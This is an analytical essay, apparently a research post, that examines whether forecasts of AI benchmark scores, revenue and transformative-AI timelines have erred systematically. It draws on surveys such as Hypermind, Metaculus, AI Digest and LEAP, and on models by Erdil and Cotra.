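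Estimates of contamination in MMLU vary widely. OpenAI checked for overlap between the test and GPT-4's training data and found about 0.6%, which could hardly affect the score. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports 13.8% contamination in a sample of 513 questions, and estimates that this adds between 3.0 and 5.4 points to scores, depending on the category. The sample has only nine questions per subject, so the 66.7% reported for philosophy means six questions. The paper also tested six models on questions that referred to their subject indirectly. Scores fell by 7.0 points on average, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. But indirect questions may also be harder to understand, so memorization may not explain the whole loss. The models included DeepSeek-R1, which came out long after GPT-4. The problem is serious enough that *MMLU-CF* (2024) offers a replacement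 test designed to be free of contamination.

Taking 7 points off GPT-4's score, the larger of these average corrections, leaves 79.4%, still well above the Hypermind crowd's median forecast of 72.5% for 2023. The same correction would matter more for 2022, cutting Chinchilla's score from 67.5% to 60.5%, only 3.4 points above the crowd's median. But this applies only if contamination inflated Chinchilla's score and not the earlier scores on which the crowd based its forecast.

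### The calculator dispute

Steinhardt gave a 50% chance that someone would try giving a model a calculator on MATH if an industry lab published a paper on mathematics that year. He expected it to help little, since a calculator had added only 4 points to PaLM's score on grade-school problems. Neither Minerva nor the 69.6% record used one. But in August 2023, researchers reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% when it could write and run programs.

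The people who wanted to exclude such results cited an early 2022 comment on a Metaculus question about MATH that set out a rule against calculators. Others found nothing in the text of Steinhardt's own question that ruled out running code. The dispute did not affect the forecasts for June 2023, because the result came too late. But the difference of 14.7 points is about three-quarters of the gain between the 2022 and 2023 records. A record set by running code is also better evidence of what a model can do with a computer than of its mathematical reasoning.

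### Which gains point to faster general progress?

Voting among 64 attempts per problem accounts for 16.7 points of the 2022 jump on MATH. It got better answers from a model Google already had, without making the model more capable. The gain is also largely a one-time one, because 64 attempts already gave 97% of the accuracy that a much larger number would. The gain from technical text may be similar, since Steinhardt estimated that Minerva had already used most of the relevant scientific papers and expected little further gain from that source. Extrapolating the 2022 jump would therefore have meant assuming that both improvements could be repeated at the same scale.

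The technical training did more than prepare Minerva for the test, however. Google did not train Minerva on MATH's own practice problems, and when its researchers tried this on the smallest version, accuracy fell from 14.1% to about 13%. Technical text and voting also raised the largest version's score on problems from MIT science courses from 7.1% to 30.8%. This is real progress in mathematics and science, but it is little evidence of how well AI was advancing in law or history.

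GPT-4's score on MMLU is better evidence of general progress than the 2022 result on MATH, which came mostly from narrower improvements. Without training for the test, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 16.4 points across 57 subjects. It also scored in the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%. But Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd had largely expected the MMLU gain, while the MATH result surprised nearly everyone.

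Hendrycks and colleagues were right that MATH needed new methods, but those methods arrived within about 15 months, and Lightman and colleagues added another a year later. Forecasters who expected a long wait whenever a task needed a new idea should expect a shorter one, at least for tasks where a program can check the answers and large models are already available to try the ideas on.

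## Do other forecasts of AI err in the same direction?

People still talk about the 2021 forecast of MATH because the result exceeded it by so much, but hardly anyone mentions that the same crowd's forecast for adversarial CIFAR-10, made in the same weeks, was too high. A list of AI forecasts drawn from memory will contain mostly beaten ones, even if forecasters overestimate progress as often as they underestimate it.

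If a perfectly calibrated crowd answers 200 independent questions about AI, about ten results will land above its 95th percentile and about ten below its 5th. If writers report only the high ones, readers will see about ten misses in the same direction, even though the crowd's forecasts were well calibrated.

Looking at the loudest public predictions about AI gives the opposite impression. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous site AI Forecast Ledger, lists such predictions. Five had come due by 4 September 2026, and the only correct one was that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad by 2025. The other four overestimated AI progress, including predictions that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

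Grading every forecast in a set avoids this problem. The annual State of AI Report (2026) ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and its staff grade all of them a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, they count 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. These predictions usually say that something will happen, so a wrong one usually means that the staff expected too much. But the staff attach no probabilities, and a hit rate of 48% is almost exactly what well-calibrated forecasters would get if they chose events they thought had an even chance.

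Forecasts that are too low can also be settled sooner than forecasts that are too high. A benchmark score can pass a forecast for 2030 at any time, but nobody can show that the forecast was too high until 2030 is over. Suppose a panel makes 100 forecasts for 2030, and within a year the best scores have passed ten of its medians. The settled forecasts then include ten that were too low and none that were too high, even if the other 90 all turn out to be. The most trustworthy sets of forecasts are therefore those in which every question had a fixed end date that has passed.

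### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus for a tournament with cash prizes. The questions covered benchmark scores, computing hardware, numbers of research publications, and economic indicators, over periods ranging from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved clearly.

One test for bias is to find the percentile of the final Metaculus forecast at which each result fell. If the forecasts are unbiased, the percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and across all 69 questions they were. Benchmark results, however, tended to land in the upper part of the forecast, so forecasters had expected too little progress. Hardware and publication results tended to land in the lower part. Economic results were also slightly low, but by no more than chance would explain.

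The overall finding of no bias therefore depends on which questions Metaculus asked. If benchmark results fell at the 65th percentile on average and an equal number of other results at the 35th, the combined average would be the 50th. In a tournament made up only of benchmark questions, the crowd would have underestimated AI.

The overestimates are weaker evidence about the pace of AI than the underestimates. The biggest misses on hardware came from a jump in the price of graphics chips, which was probably due to supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Some hardware questions were about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of new papers in a six-month window may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field.

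The tournament forecasts were not very accurate in general. Metaculus scores a forecast by comparing the probability it gave the actual result with the probability from a flat distribution over the allowed range. The average score in this tournament, on a base-2 logarithmic scale, was 0.70, or 1.6 times the flat probability. The average for all questions of this type on the site was 2.17, or 4.5 times. Comparing the tournament with the site average is a little unfair, because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus.

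About 70% of the forecasts beat the flat distribution, which is better than it sounds because even a perfect forecaster does not always beat it. For example, the sum of two dice has eleven possible values, and someone who knows the exact odds will beat a flat guess on only about two-thirds of rolls, because the rest give rare sums such as 2 or 12.

Unlike the 2022 MATH result, none of the biggest misses came from a paper published just before the deadline. When the forecasts were too high, the result fell below the 10th percentile more than half the time, whereas a calibrated forecaster would see that one time in five. So the crowd was too sure that progress would not be much slower than it expected, as well as biased on benchmarks.

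Before the MATH result, the overall record did not suggest that forecasters underestimate AI progress. An analysis of 64 resolved Metaculus questions, published in July 2021, found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Forecasts on another series of Metaculus questions, from late 2019 and early 2020, showed no bias across the 34 that resolved. The Hypermind contest opened a month after the 2021 analysis, so entrants who had read that analysis had, if anything, a slight reason to lower their forecasts.

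### What researchers expected

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, asked machine-learning experts in 2016 and 2022 when AI would reach many milestones. According to Planned Obsolescence, the 2016 answers were reasonably well calibrated, with errors in both directions. Progress was slower than the experts expected in games and robotics, and faster in language, including programming.

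The answers from mid-2022 were worse. The experts thought AI would take years to write an essay for a high-school history class, or to answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert. According to Piper and her co-author, ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months. They name only these two milestones from the list, though, and a milestone that arrives early is easier to notice than one that is running late.

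In December 2024, AI Impacts ran another survey, of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that their median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. These are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released what it said was a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

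Mathematicians have not finished checking the proof, which OpenAI published with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean version does not match the written paper. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution, so the forecast was probably wrong by decades. Todd himself had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%, which he calls "woefully off".

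The survey also fits the pattern from 2016, when experts underestimated progress in language and overestimated progress in robotics. Mathematics and programming are done in symbols, and a computer can often check the answers. A survey that combines them with physical tasks can look well calibrated on average while being wrong about both kinds of task.

### The survey for 2025

AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey that comes closer than most to a complete set of forecasts. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents. Every question was about the state of AI on 31 December 2025, so beaten forecasts did not come due before the others.

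Five questions were about benchmarks related to AI research. RE-Bench has open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and human experts get 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software faults to repair. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, OSWorld tests whether an AI system can operate a computer, and FrontierMath has several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems. Two more questions were about the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (the latest month's revenue times twelve) and the share of Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem.

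Epoch AI published the results. Between 111 and 149 people per question also gave an 80% range, and the last column shows how many of those ranges contained the result.

| Question | Starting value shown | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
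| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Company revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Public concern | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

On the five benchmarks, about 81% of the respondents' 80% ranges contained the result, almost exactly the share that should. The respondents may look more accurate on OSWorld than they were, because Epoch AI raised that result from 66.3% after first publishing it. Even so, they did far better than Hypermind's forecasters did in 2022.

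The accurate forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. Halfway through the survey, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had raised the record from 2% to about 24%. That already beat the median forecast of the people who had answered before the announcement, a year before the date they were forecasting for. The people who answered afterwards forecast somewhat too high. The overall median of 40% was accurate because the survey combined the two groups.

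The later group had also taken o3's score of 24% at face value, though OpenAI had measured it internally. The question resolved on Epoch AI's own tests, which later gave o3 at most 18.7%, so anyone who extrapolated from 24% started too high.

Starting values also mattered for Cybench, a hacking test and the worst miss among the benchmarks. The organisers told respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45% for an OpenAI model. Many respondents also thought that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, which might draw scrutiny. Because that argument concerns what companies would publish rather than what their systems could do, part of this miss is not evidence about the pace of AI.

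The forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified erred in the other direction. Some respondents reasoned that the record was already 72% and that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores begin to climb. But the 72% was o3's score with five attempts at each problem, and the survey allowed only one. Some of the test's problems are also faulty, and all the models that Epoch AI had run had together solved only 87% of the test, slightly less than the forecast.

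The largest error was in the revenue forecasts. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, since the companies' true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but correcting it would have removed only a small part of the error. Epoch AI found that many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, while it actually grew about 4.8 times in a year. Tripling the correct starting figure gives $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion.

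Respondents also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its models' official risk level for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. The last is debatable, because AI Digest had said in 2025 that nobody could settle that question after OpenAI replaced the framework the question referred to.

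These respondents were unusual. AI Digest recruited them mostly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their good record on benchmarks is evidence that people with that outlook could forecast a year ahead, but not that forecasters in general had improved.

### LEAP

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, superforecasters and a sample of the public. The panel's benchmark forecasts look much more like those of 2022.

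The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey held from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the highest score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level forecast for the end of 2030.

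The miss looks larger than it was because the test is very small. A reader pointed out that it has 15 problems, so each is worth almost seven percentage points. When the panel answered, the best four models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The median expert had in effect predicted two in 2026 and five in 2030.

Luck could therefore have played some part. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 problems about one time in twenty. If ten such models took the test and their luck were independent, at least one would do so about 39% of the time, and the record is the highest score any model gets. But Todd, a member of the panel, gives the record at the end of 2025 as 53%, or eight problems. Luck cannot explain that score, because a 14% model would do that well less than once in a thousand tries.

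Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 was 23%, well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public, but still far too low. He also underestimated progress on FrontierMath. After joining the panel in August 2025, he predicted 32% for the end of 2026, again higher than most. The record was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI Digest's respondents, who made their forecasts about eight months before Todd, had expected 40% for the end of 2025, which was more progress in less time than he predicted.

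The panel's most recent benchmark forecast is for the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that it completes at a given success rate. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts of the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Experts expected 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3.

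On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's median. The other two medians were only about 10% higher than METR's figure, with seven and a half months left, and the record had just doubled in under three weeks. Unless METR's measurements stall, both will probably turn out too low. The forecast was low mainly because it implied too slow a growth rate. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months.

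The same survey asked when the horizon would reach eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Combined with their forecast for 2026, the experts' answer implies that the horizon will then take about two and a half to three years to double, which is several times slower than the growth they expect this year. The two medians need not be consistent, since each comes from a separate set of answers, but the expected slowdown is hard to reconcile with the record so far.

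Forecasts of AI revenue and use at work were also too low. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. He also reports that most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 5.7%. However, most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

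Both selection problems could affect LEAP's apparent record. It includes dozens of questions, the institute and Todd have highlighted the ones with striking results, and several of the forecasts are for dates still in the future. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for 2026 may prove too high. Selection is a poor explanation for the FrontierMath error, though, since even a panelist more optimistic than most was off by 62 points with three months left.

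One LEAP forecast is still in dispute. ForecastBench tests how well AI systems predict real events, with superforecasters' answers as the standard to beat. The institute's summary, quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), described superforecasters as the most bullish group, with a median of 2028 for AI systems to beat them. Good Judgment thinks the full report gives a different picture. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that by July 2026 the institute's analysis suggested AI had drawn level. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human standard dates from 2024 and becomes a less reliable comparison each month. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection is reasonable. Drawing level is also not the same as winning,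 so the question remains open.

### A scenario that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might advance to superhuman ability, is the best-known forecast that has so far proved too fast. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025, and Lifland co-wrote it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group gave each measurable prediction a pace, where 1 means that events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 that they moved half as fast. It estimated the overall pace at about 0.65.

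The individual predictions behind that number varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. The scenario had coding agents scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The estimate also depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the group averaged by category. A simple average would have given 0.75, and the median 0.84.

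On METR's time horizon, the result depends heavily on which forecast curve progress is compared with. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of one curve from the authors' model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they published, which contained an error.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judged the scenario more favorably in October 2025, finding it only weeks ahead of events. One reason is that it credits Claude Opus 4.1 with 80% on SWE-bench Verified rather than 74.5%. The higher score appears to include many parallel attempts, with a program choosing among them. A reader objected that such scores may not count, and that even if they did, progress was a third slower than the scenario predicted.

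According to Todd, events in the second half of 2026 were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. But in September Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the leading company in the scenario.

Events that move more slowly than *AI 2027* do not show that its authors expect too much. One of them explained, in reply to readers of the October post, that the scenario was faster than their median forecast and close to the year they thought most likely. Another reader described why the two differ. Suppose a story has ten consecutive steps, and each takes one month with probability 50%, two months with 25% and four months with 25%. The most likely length of each step is one month, so a story built from the most likely steps lasts ten months. But the steps take 20 months on average, and the chance of finishing in ten is about one in 1,000. Events will usually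 take about twice as long as the story, even if every estimate in it was right. The author replied that the group had not worked quite so mechanically, but the effect probably accounts for some of the gap.

### Why low scores produce low forecasts

The direction of the error on benchmarks seems to depend on how high the record already is. Forecasters were far too low on MATH and LiveCodeBench Pro, when the record on each was 7%, and on Cybench, when the record was 35%. Both the AI Digest survey and *AI 2027* were too high on SWE-bench Verified, where the scores forecasters could see ranged from 55% to 72%. The forecasts for MATH in 2023, which started from 50%, were close.

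Todd draws his explanation from his own mistakes, saying he had not appreciated that on a logarithmic scale a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. Near the top of a test, equal steps on the scale must instead produce smaller and smaller gains in points, since scores cannot pass 100%. A simple model with both properties doubles the odds of a right answer (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) each period. The table applies this model from a starting score of 7% and compares each score with the forecast of someone who expects the last period's gain in points to repeat.

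| Period | Score | Guess from the last gain | Error of the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | – | – |
| 1 | 13% | – | – |
| 2 | 23% | 19% | Too low |
| 3 | 38% | 33% | Too low |
| 4 | 55% | 52% | Too low |
| 5 | 71% | 72% | Slightly too high |
| 6 | 83% | 87% | Too high |
| 7 | 91% | 95% | Too high |

Progress is steady in this model, but a forecaster who extrapolates in percentage points will forecast too low in the first half of a benchmark's life and too high in the second. Most forecasting questions are about new, hard tests, which are still in the first half. A long run of beaten forecasts could therefore come from the choice of tests, even if AI progress isn't accelerating.

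The pattern rests on a few cases, and Hypermind's low forecast for MMLU in 2023 does not fit it, because the record was already 67.5%.

The model also doesn't cover money or attention. Revenue isn't near a ceiling, and forecasters underestimated it in both recent surveys. Forecasts on the Metaculus questions about economic indicators were slightly too high, but most of those questions were due before ChatGPT's release or soon after it. Forecasts of attention have been too high, both for research papers in the Metaculus tournament and for public concern in 2025. Epoch AI suspects that people who work on a technology overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it.

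### Have forecasters corrected themselves?

Forecasters' errors on benchmarks have not shrunk year by year, as they should have if forecasters had learned from 2022. Errors did shrink for Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd in 2023, and for AI Digest's respondents in the survey for 2025, but LEAP's later forecasts were much too low. The Forecasting Research Institute published its grading of the XPT in September 2025, and two months later its own panel still gave only 14% for LiveCodeBench Pro.

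Forecast errors depend more on who made the forecast than on when they made it. Todd ranks superforecasters and the public as having underestimated progress the most, followed by AI experts. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and he suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. This ranking does not always hold. LEAP's superforecasters expected AI to reach METR's eight-hour horizon two years earlier than its experts did, so some superforecasters may have adjusted.

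A group can also be accurate without having learned anything. AI Digest's respondents already believed in fast progress, and progress that year was fast. In a slow year, most of their forecasts in the table would have been too high, and a more cautious panel would have looked more skilled. Distinguishing skill from a lucky outlook takes several years of results from the same people under varying conditions.

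Todd is one of the few forecasters who have described changing their method. Early in 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he set many of his forecasts halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. By the end of the year he had moved to the faster trend and begun to think in logarithms. He says his forecasts have been more accurate since then, but that period is less than a year.

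Forecasters who overcorrect for past underestimates will overestimate progress, as those who answered just after o3 did on FrontierMath. Metaculus has opened a question on whether its own crowd will keep underestimating benchmarks, which gives its users a reason to look for the bias and remove it. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announces a successor to the AI Digest survey, which is due at the end of 2026, as are several of LEAP's forecasts. Any of these forecasts that were too high will be identifiable by then, as well as any that were too low.

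## Do beaten benchmark forecasts say when transformative AI will arrive?

Forecasters have often underestimated how well AI would do on new, hard benchmarks, and people draw different conclusions from this. Some think AI is advancing faster than expected, so transformative AI will arrive sooner. Some think that people whose benchmark forecasts are too low also set their timelines too late. Others conclude only that forecasters know less about AI than they believe, so everyone's timeline should span a wider range of dates.

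Higher benchmark scores are evidence that transformative AI will arrive sooner only if the benchmarks track the abilities it depends on and the gains are larger than the timeline already assumed. Someone who was sure in 2021 that machines would soon solve competition mathematics learned little about the date from Minerva's results.

A low benchmark forecast implies a late timeline only if whatever caused it also affects the timeline. A belief that deep learning would soon stall would affect both, while ignorance of the current record would affect only the benchmark forecast.

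Wider timelines are justified if people's forecast ranges are generally too narrow. A wider timeline puts more probability on both the next few years and dates after 2100, so the median can stay the same.

### What a higher score is worth

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades. Eli Lifland's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do) was around 2031 when the two views were compared. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how far each treats benchmarks as a measure of progress towards AGI. They could therefore agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

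People with short timelines often estimate when AI systems will reach the top of the hardest relevant benchmarks, then how long it will take to get from doing well on the tests to doing the real work. A beaten benchmark forecast is direct evidence about the first estimate only. The invented numbers below, in years, illustrate how much the arrival date of transformative AI depends on the second.

| | Until benchmarks saturate | To close the gap | Total | Total if benchmarks saturate twice as fast | Total if the gap also closes twice as fast |
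|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Large gap | 4 | 16 | 20 | 18 | 10 |

Someone who believes in the large gap can accept that benchmark scores are rising twice as fast as expected and still move their forecast for transformative AI only two years earlier. To move it ten years earlier, they would have to believe that whatever is raising the scores is also closing the gap.

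Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, gives reasons to doubt that benchmark results show when transformative AI will arrive. He points out that no benchmark measures how close AI systems are to fully automating remote work, meaning jobs that people can do from home. Extrapolating labour's share of the US economy would put full automation a century or more away. He thinks people with short timelines are extrapolating how impressive the systems seem, and nobody knows how impressive a system must seem before it can do a remote worker's job.

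Erdil also expects narrow tests of writing, coding and reasoning to be misleading. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at longer tasks such as researching a question online. Their advantage shrinks as the work gets closer to what human brains do well. His median estimate was that AI would automate remote work in about 20 years, and he gave a 30% chance of it happening within ten. In an earlier debate, *AI Timelines*, he had given a median of 40 years until AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs, while Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy gave 13 and Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI gave 4. All three had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question.

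METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to speed up threefold before 2029, and how much benchmark results would change their estimates. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups agreed that scores above human level on RE-Bench, whose tasks take people about a day, would change their estimates little, partly because many already expected such scores by 2027. One participant compared the likely gains to those of a school that teaches to the test.

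The participants also considered a harder achievement, AI systems beating human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. That raised the superforecasters' median to 18%, but the experts' only to 20.5%. These medians could easily shift, since there were only 18 participants. Still, the superforecasters treated the month-long projects as much stronger evidence than the benchmark.

RE-Bench also leaves out much of what makes research hard. Epoch AI describes the benchmark's tasks as clean, with good feedback and little going on in parallel, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a speaker who expects some benchmarks to last for years points out that AI systems still can't do plenty of things.

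### Impressive and useful

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, thinks AI models are becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful only at the rate people with long timelines predict. If he is right, both sides can claim that events support them.

Epoch AI sees AI companies' revenue as a possible counterexample, because it grew much faster in 2025 than even AI Digest's optimistic respondents expected. It has kept growing quickly since.

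Erdil prefers revenue to benchmarks as a guide to when transformative AI will arrive. He estimated that workers in remote-capable jobs earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide, and asked when the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, would reach that level. In April 2025 he calculated that it would take seven or eight years if growth did not slow. He expected it to slow, as it did for internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation.

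Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2026 was $96.2 billion, up 106% from a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). The table shows Erdil's extrapolations repeated from this newer starting point, an annual rate of about $385 billion.

| Assumption about growth | Erdil, April 2025 | From July 2026 revenue |
|---|---|---|
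| Continues at the same percentage rate | 2032–2033 | About 2032 |
| Percentage rate falls by about 30% with each doubling | Several decades away | About 2048 |
| Same number of dollars added each year | Centuries away | About a century away |

In 2025, Erdil saw Nvidia's annual revenue growing in a straight line, by about $20 billion each quarter. Over the past year it has grown much faster, by about $50 billion a quarter. But the date that assumes no slowdown has hardly moved, because it already assumed this kind of growth. The first two rows are 16 years apart because they differ on whether growth will slow, and one more year of fast growth doesn't settle that.

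Revenue is also an imperfect measure of usefulness, since Nvidia's customers are partly betting on future demand. Erdil calculated that in 2025 AI companies earned only about $10,000 a year for each top-end chip in use, roughly the world's average output per person. That figure had not risen since ChatGPT's release, so the industry's revenue had grown because it ran more chips.

Evidence from programming fits Patel's description better. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

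One explanation is that writing code is only part of producing software. Suppose coding is 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while the rest is unchanged. A release then takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or 77%, of the time it used to, which allows 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time, there would be only 56% more. The real share is unknown, and the 180% gain is the top of a range, but the example shows how a large gain in one ability can produce a small gain in output.

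That supports Erdil's view that the gap between tests and real work is wide, at least for now, but it does not show how long the gap will last. If AI systems learn to review, test and plan software, not just write it, releases could catch up quickly.

### Do low benchmark forecasts go with late timelines?

If the people who underestimated progress on benchmarks also expected transformative AI too late, accurate short-range forecasters should tend to hold different long-range views from inaccurate ones. To look for this pattern, the Forecasting Research Institute sorted the XPT's participants into four groups based on their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

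This result is weaker than it appears, because accuracy scores reflect both skill and luck. If a fraction f of the variation in scores reflects lasting skill, the observed correlation will be about √f times the true one. If f is one-fifth, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and long-range beliefs would appear as about 0.13. Among 169 people, chance alone produces a correlation further than 0.15 from zero about one time in twenty, so a study of this size would miss the relationship more often than not. The 38 resolved questions also covered topics other than AI, such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. A score based only on the AI questions would depend on a handful of related outcomes, so luck would affect it even more.

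The institute's test also compares participants with one another, so it cannot detect a mistake they all share. If every participant's timeline were ten years too late, the correlation between accuracy and timelines would be the same. The institute also measured beliefs about risk, which are an imperfect guide to timelines because someone can expect transformative AI in 2035 and think it will be safe.

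Comparing whole groups slightly supports the idea that forecasters who underestimate benchmark progress also expect advanced AI too late. The superforecasters underestimated AI benchmarks more than the experts did, and they also expected advanced AI later. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute, gives a median date of 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts. But the groups differ in many other ways, and nobody yet knows which date is more accurate.

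The AI Digest survey allows a closer comparison, because respondents gave both benchmark forecasts and the year in which they expected high-level machine intelligence. On the benchmark questions, those who expected it by 2030 averaged −0.014 and those who expected it later averaged +0.059, where higher is better. Epoch AI reports a p-value of 0.39, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear 39% of the time if the groups were equally good at forecasting. The gap is also tiny compared with the range of individual scores, which ran from about −6 to 2.

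The survey therefore gives no evidence that people with long timelines are worse at forecasting benchmarks. Its hundreds of respondents make the comparison between these particular people fairly precise, but it had only five benchmark questions, all about the same year. People with short timelines tended to forecast higher scores, and the results landed near the middle of all the forecasts, so neither group had much advantage. Unusually fast or slow progress that year would have made one group more accurate, whichever group was right about the long run.

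Revenue might have better separated people with short and long timelines, since those with long timelines often doubt that benchmark gains will turn into useful work. Epoch AI's comparison covers only the benchmarks.

### How errors about inputs move a date

Some forecasts connect to a timeline more directly than test scores do. In her 2020 biological anchors model, Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI system with the methods of that year. She used comparisons such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime, or the computation evolution needed to produce the human brain. She then forecast when a company could afford that much computing power. The date depends on how fast computing gets cheaper, how fast companies raise their spending, and how fast better algorithms reduce the amount needed. If the combined gain from these three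 trends must reach a factor of 10ⁿ, and it multiplies by g each year, it takes n / log₁₀(g) years.

XPT participants forecast quantities close to some of the inputs to Cotra's biological anchors model. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' medians into the model and kept Cotra's other assumptions.

| | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
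| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the computing needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance that enough computing is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2050, later revised to 2040 | About 2090 |

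The superforecasters' forecasts moved the median by 40 years or more. Hadshar found that spending growth made the biggest difference. Over 25 years, spending grows about a thousandfold if it doubles every 2.5 years and eightfold if it doubles every 8.4 years. Cotra's model slows this growth once spending reaches about 1% of the largest economy's output, which makes the difference smaller but still very large.

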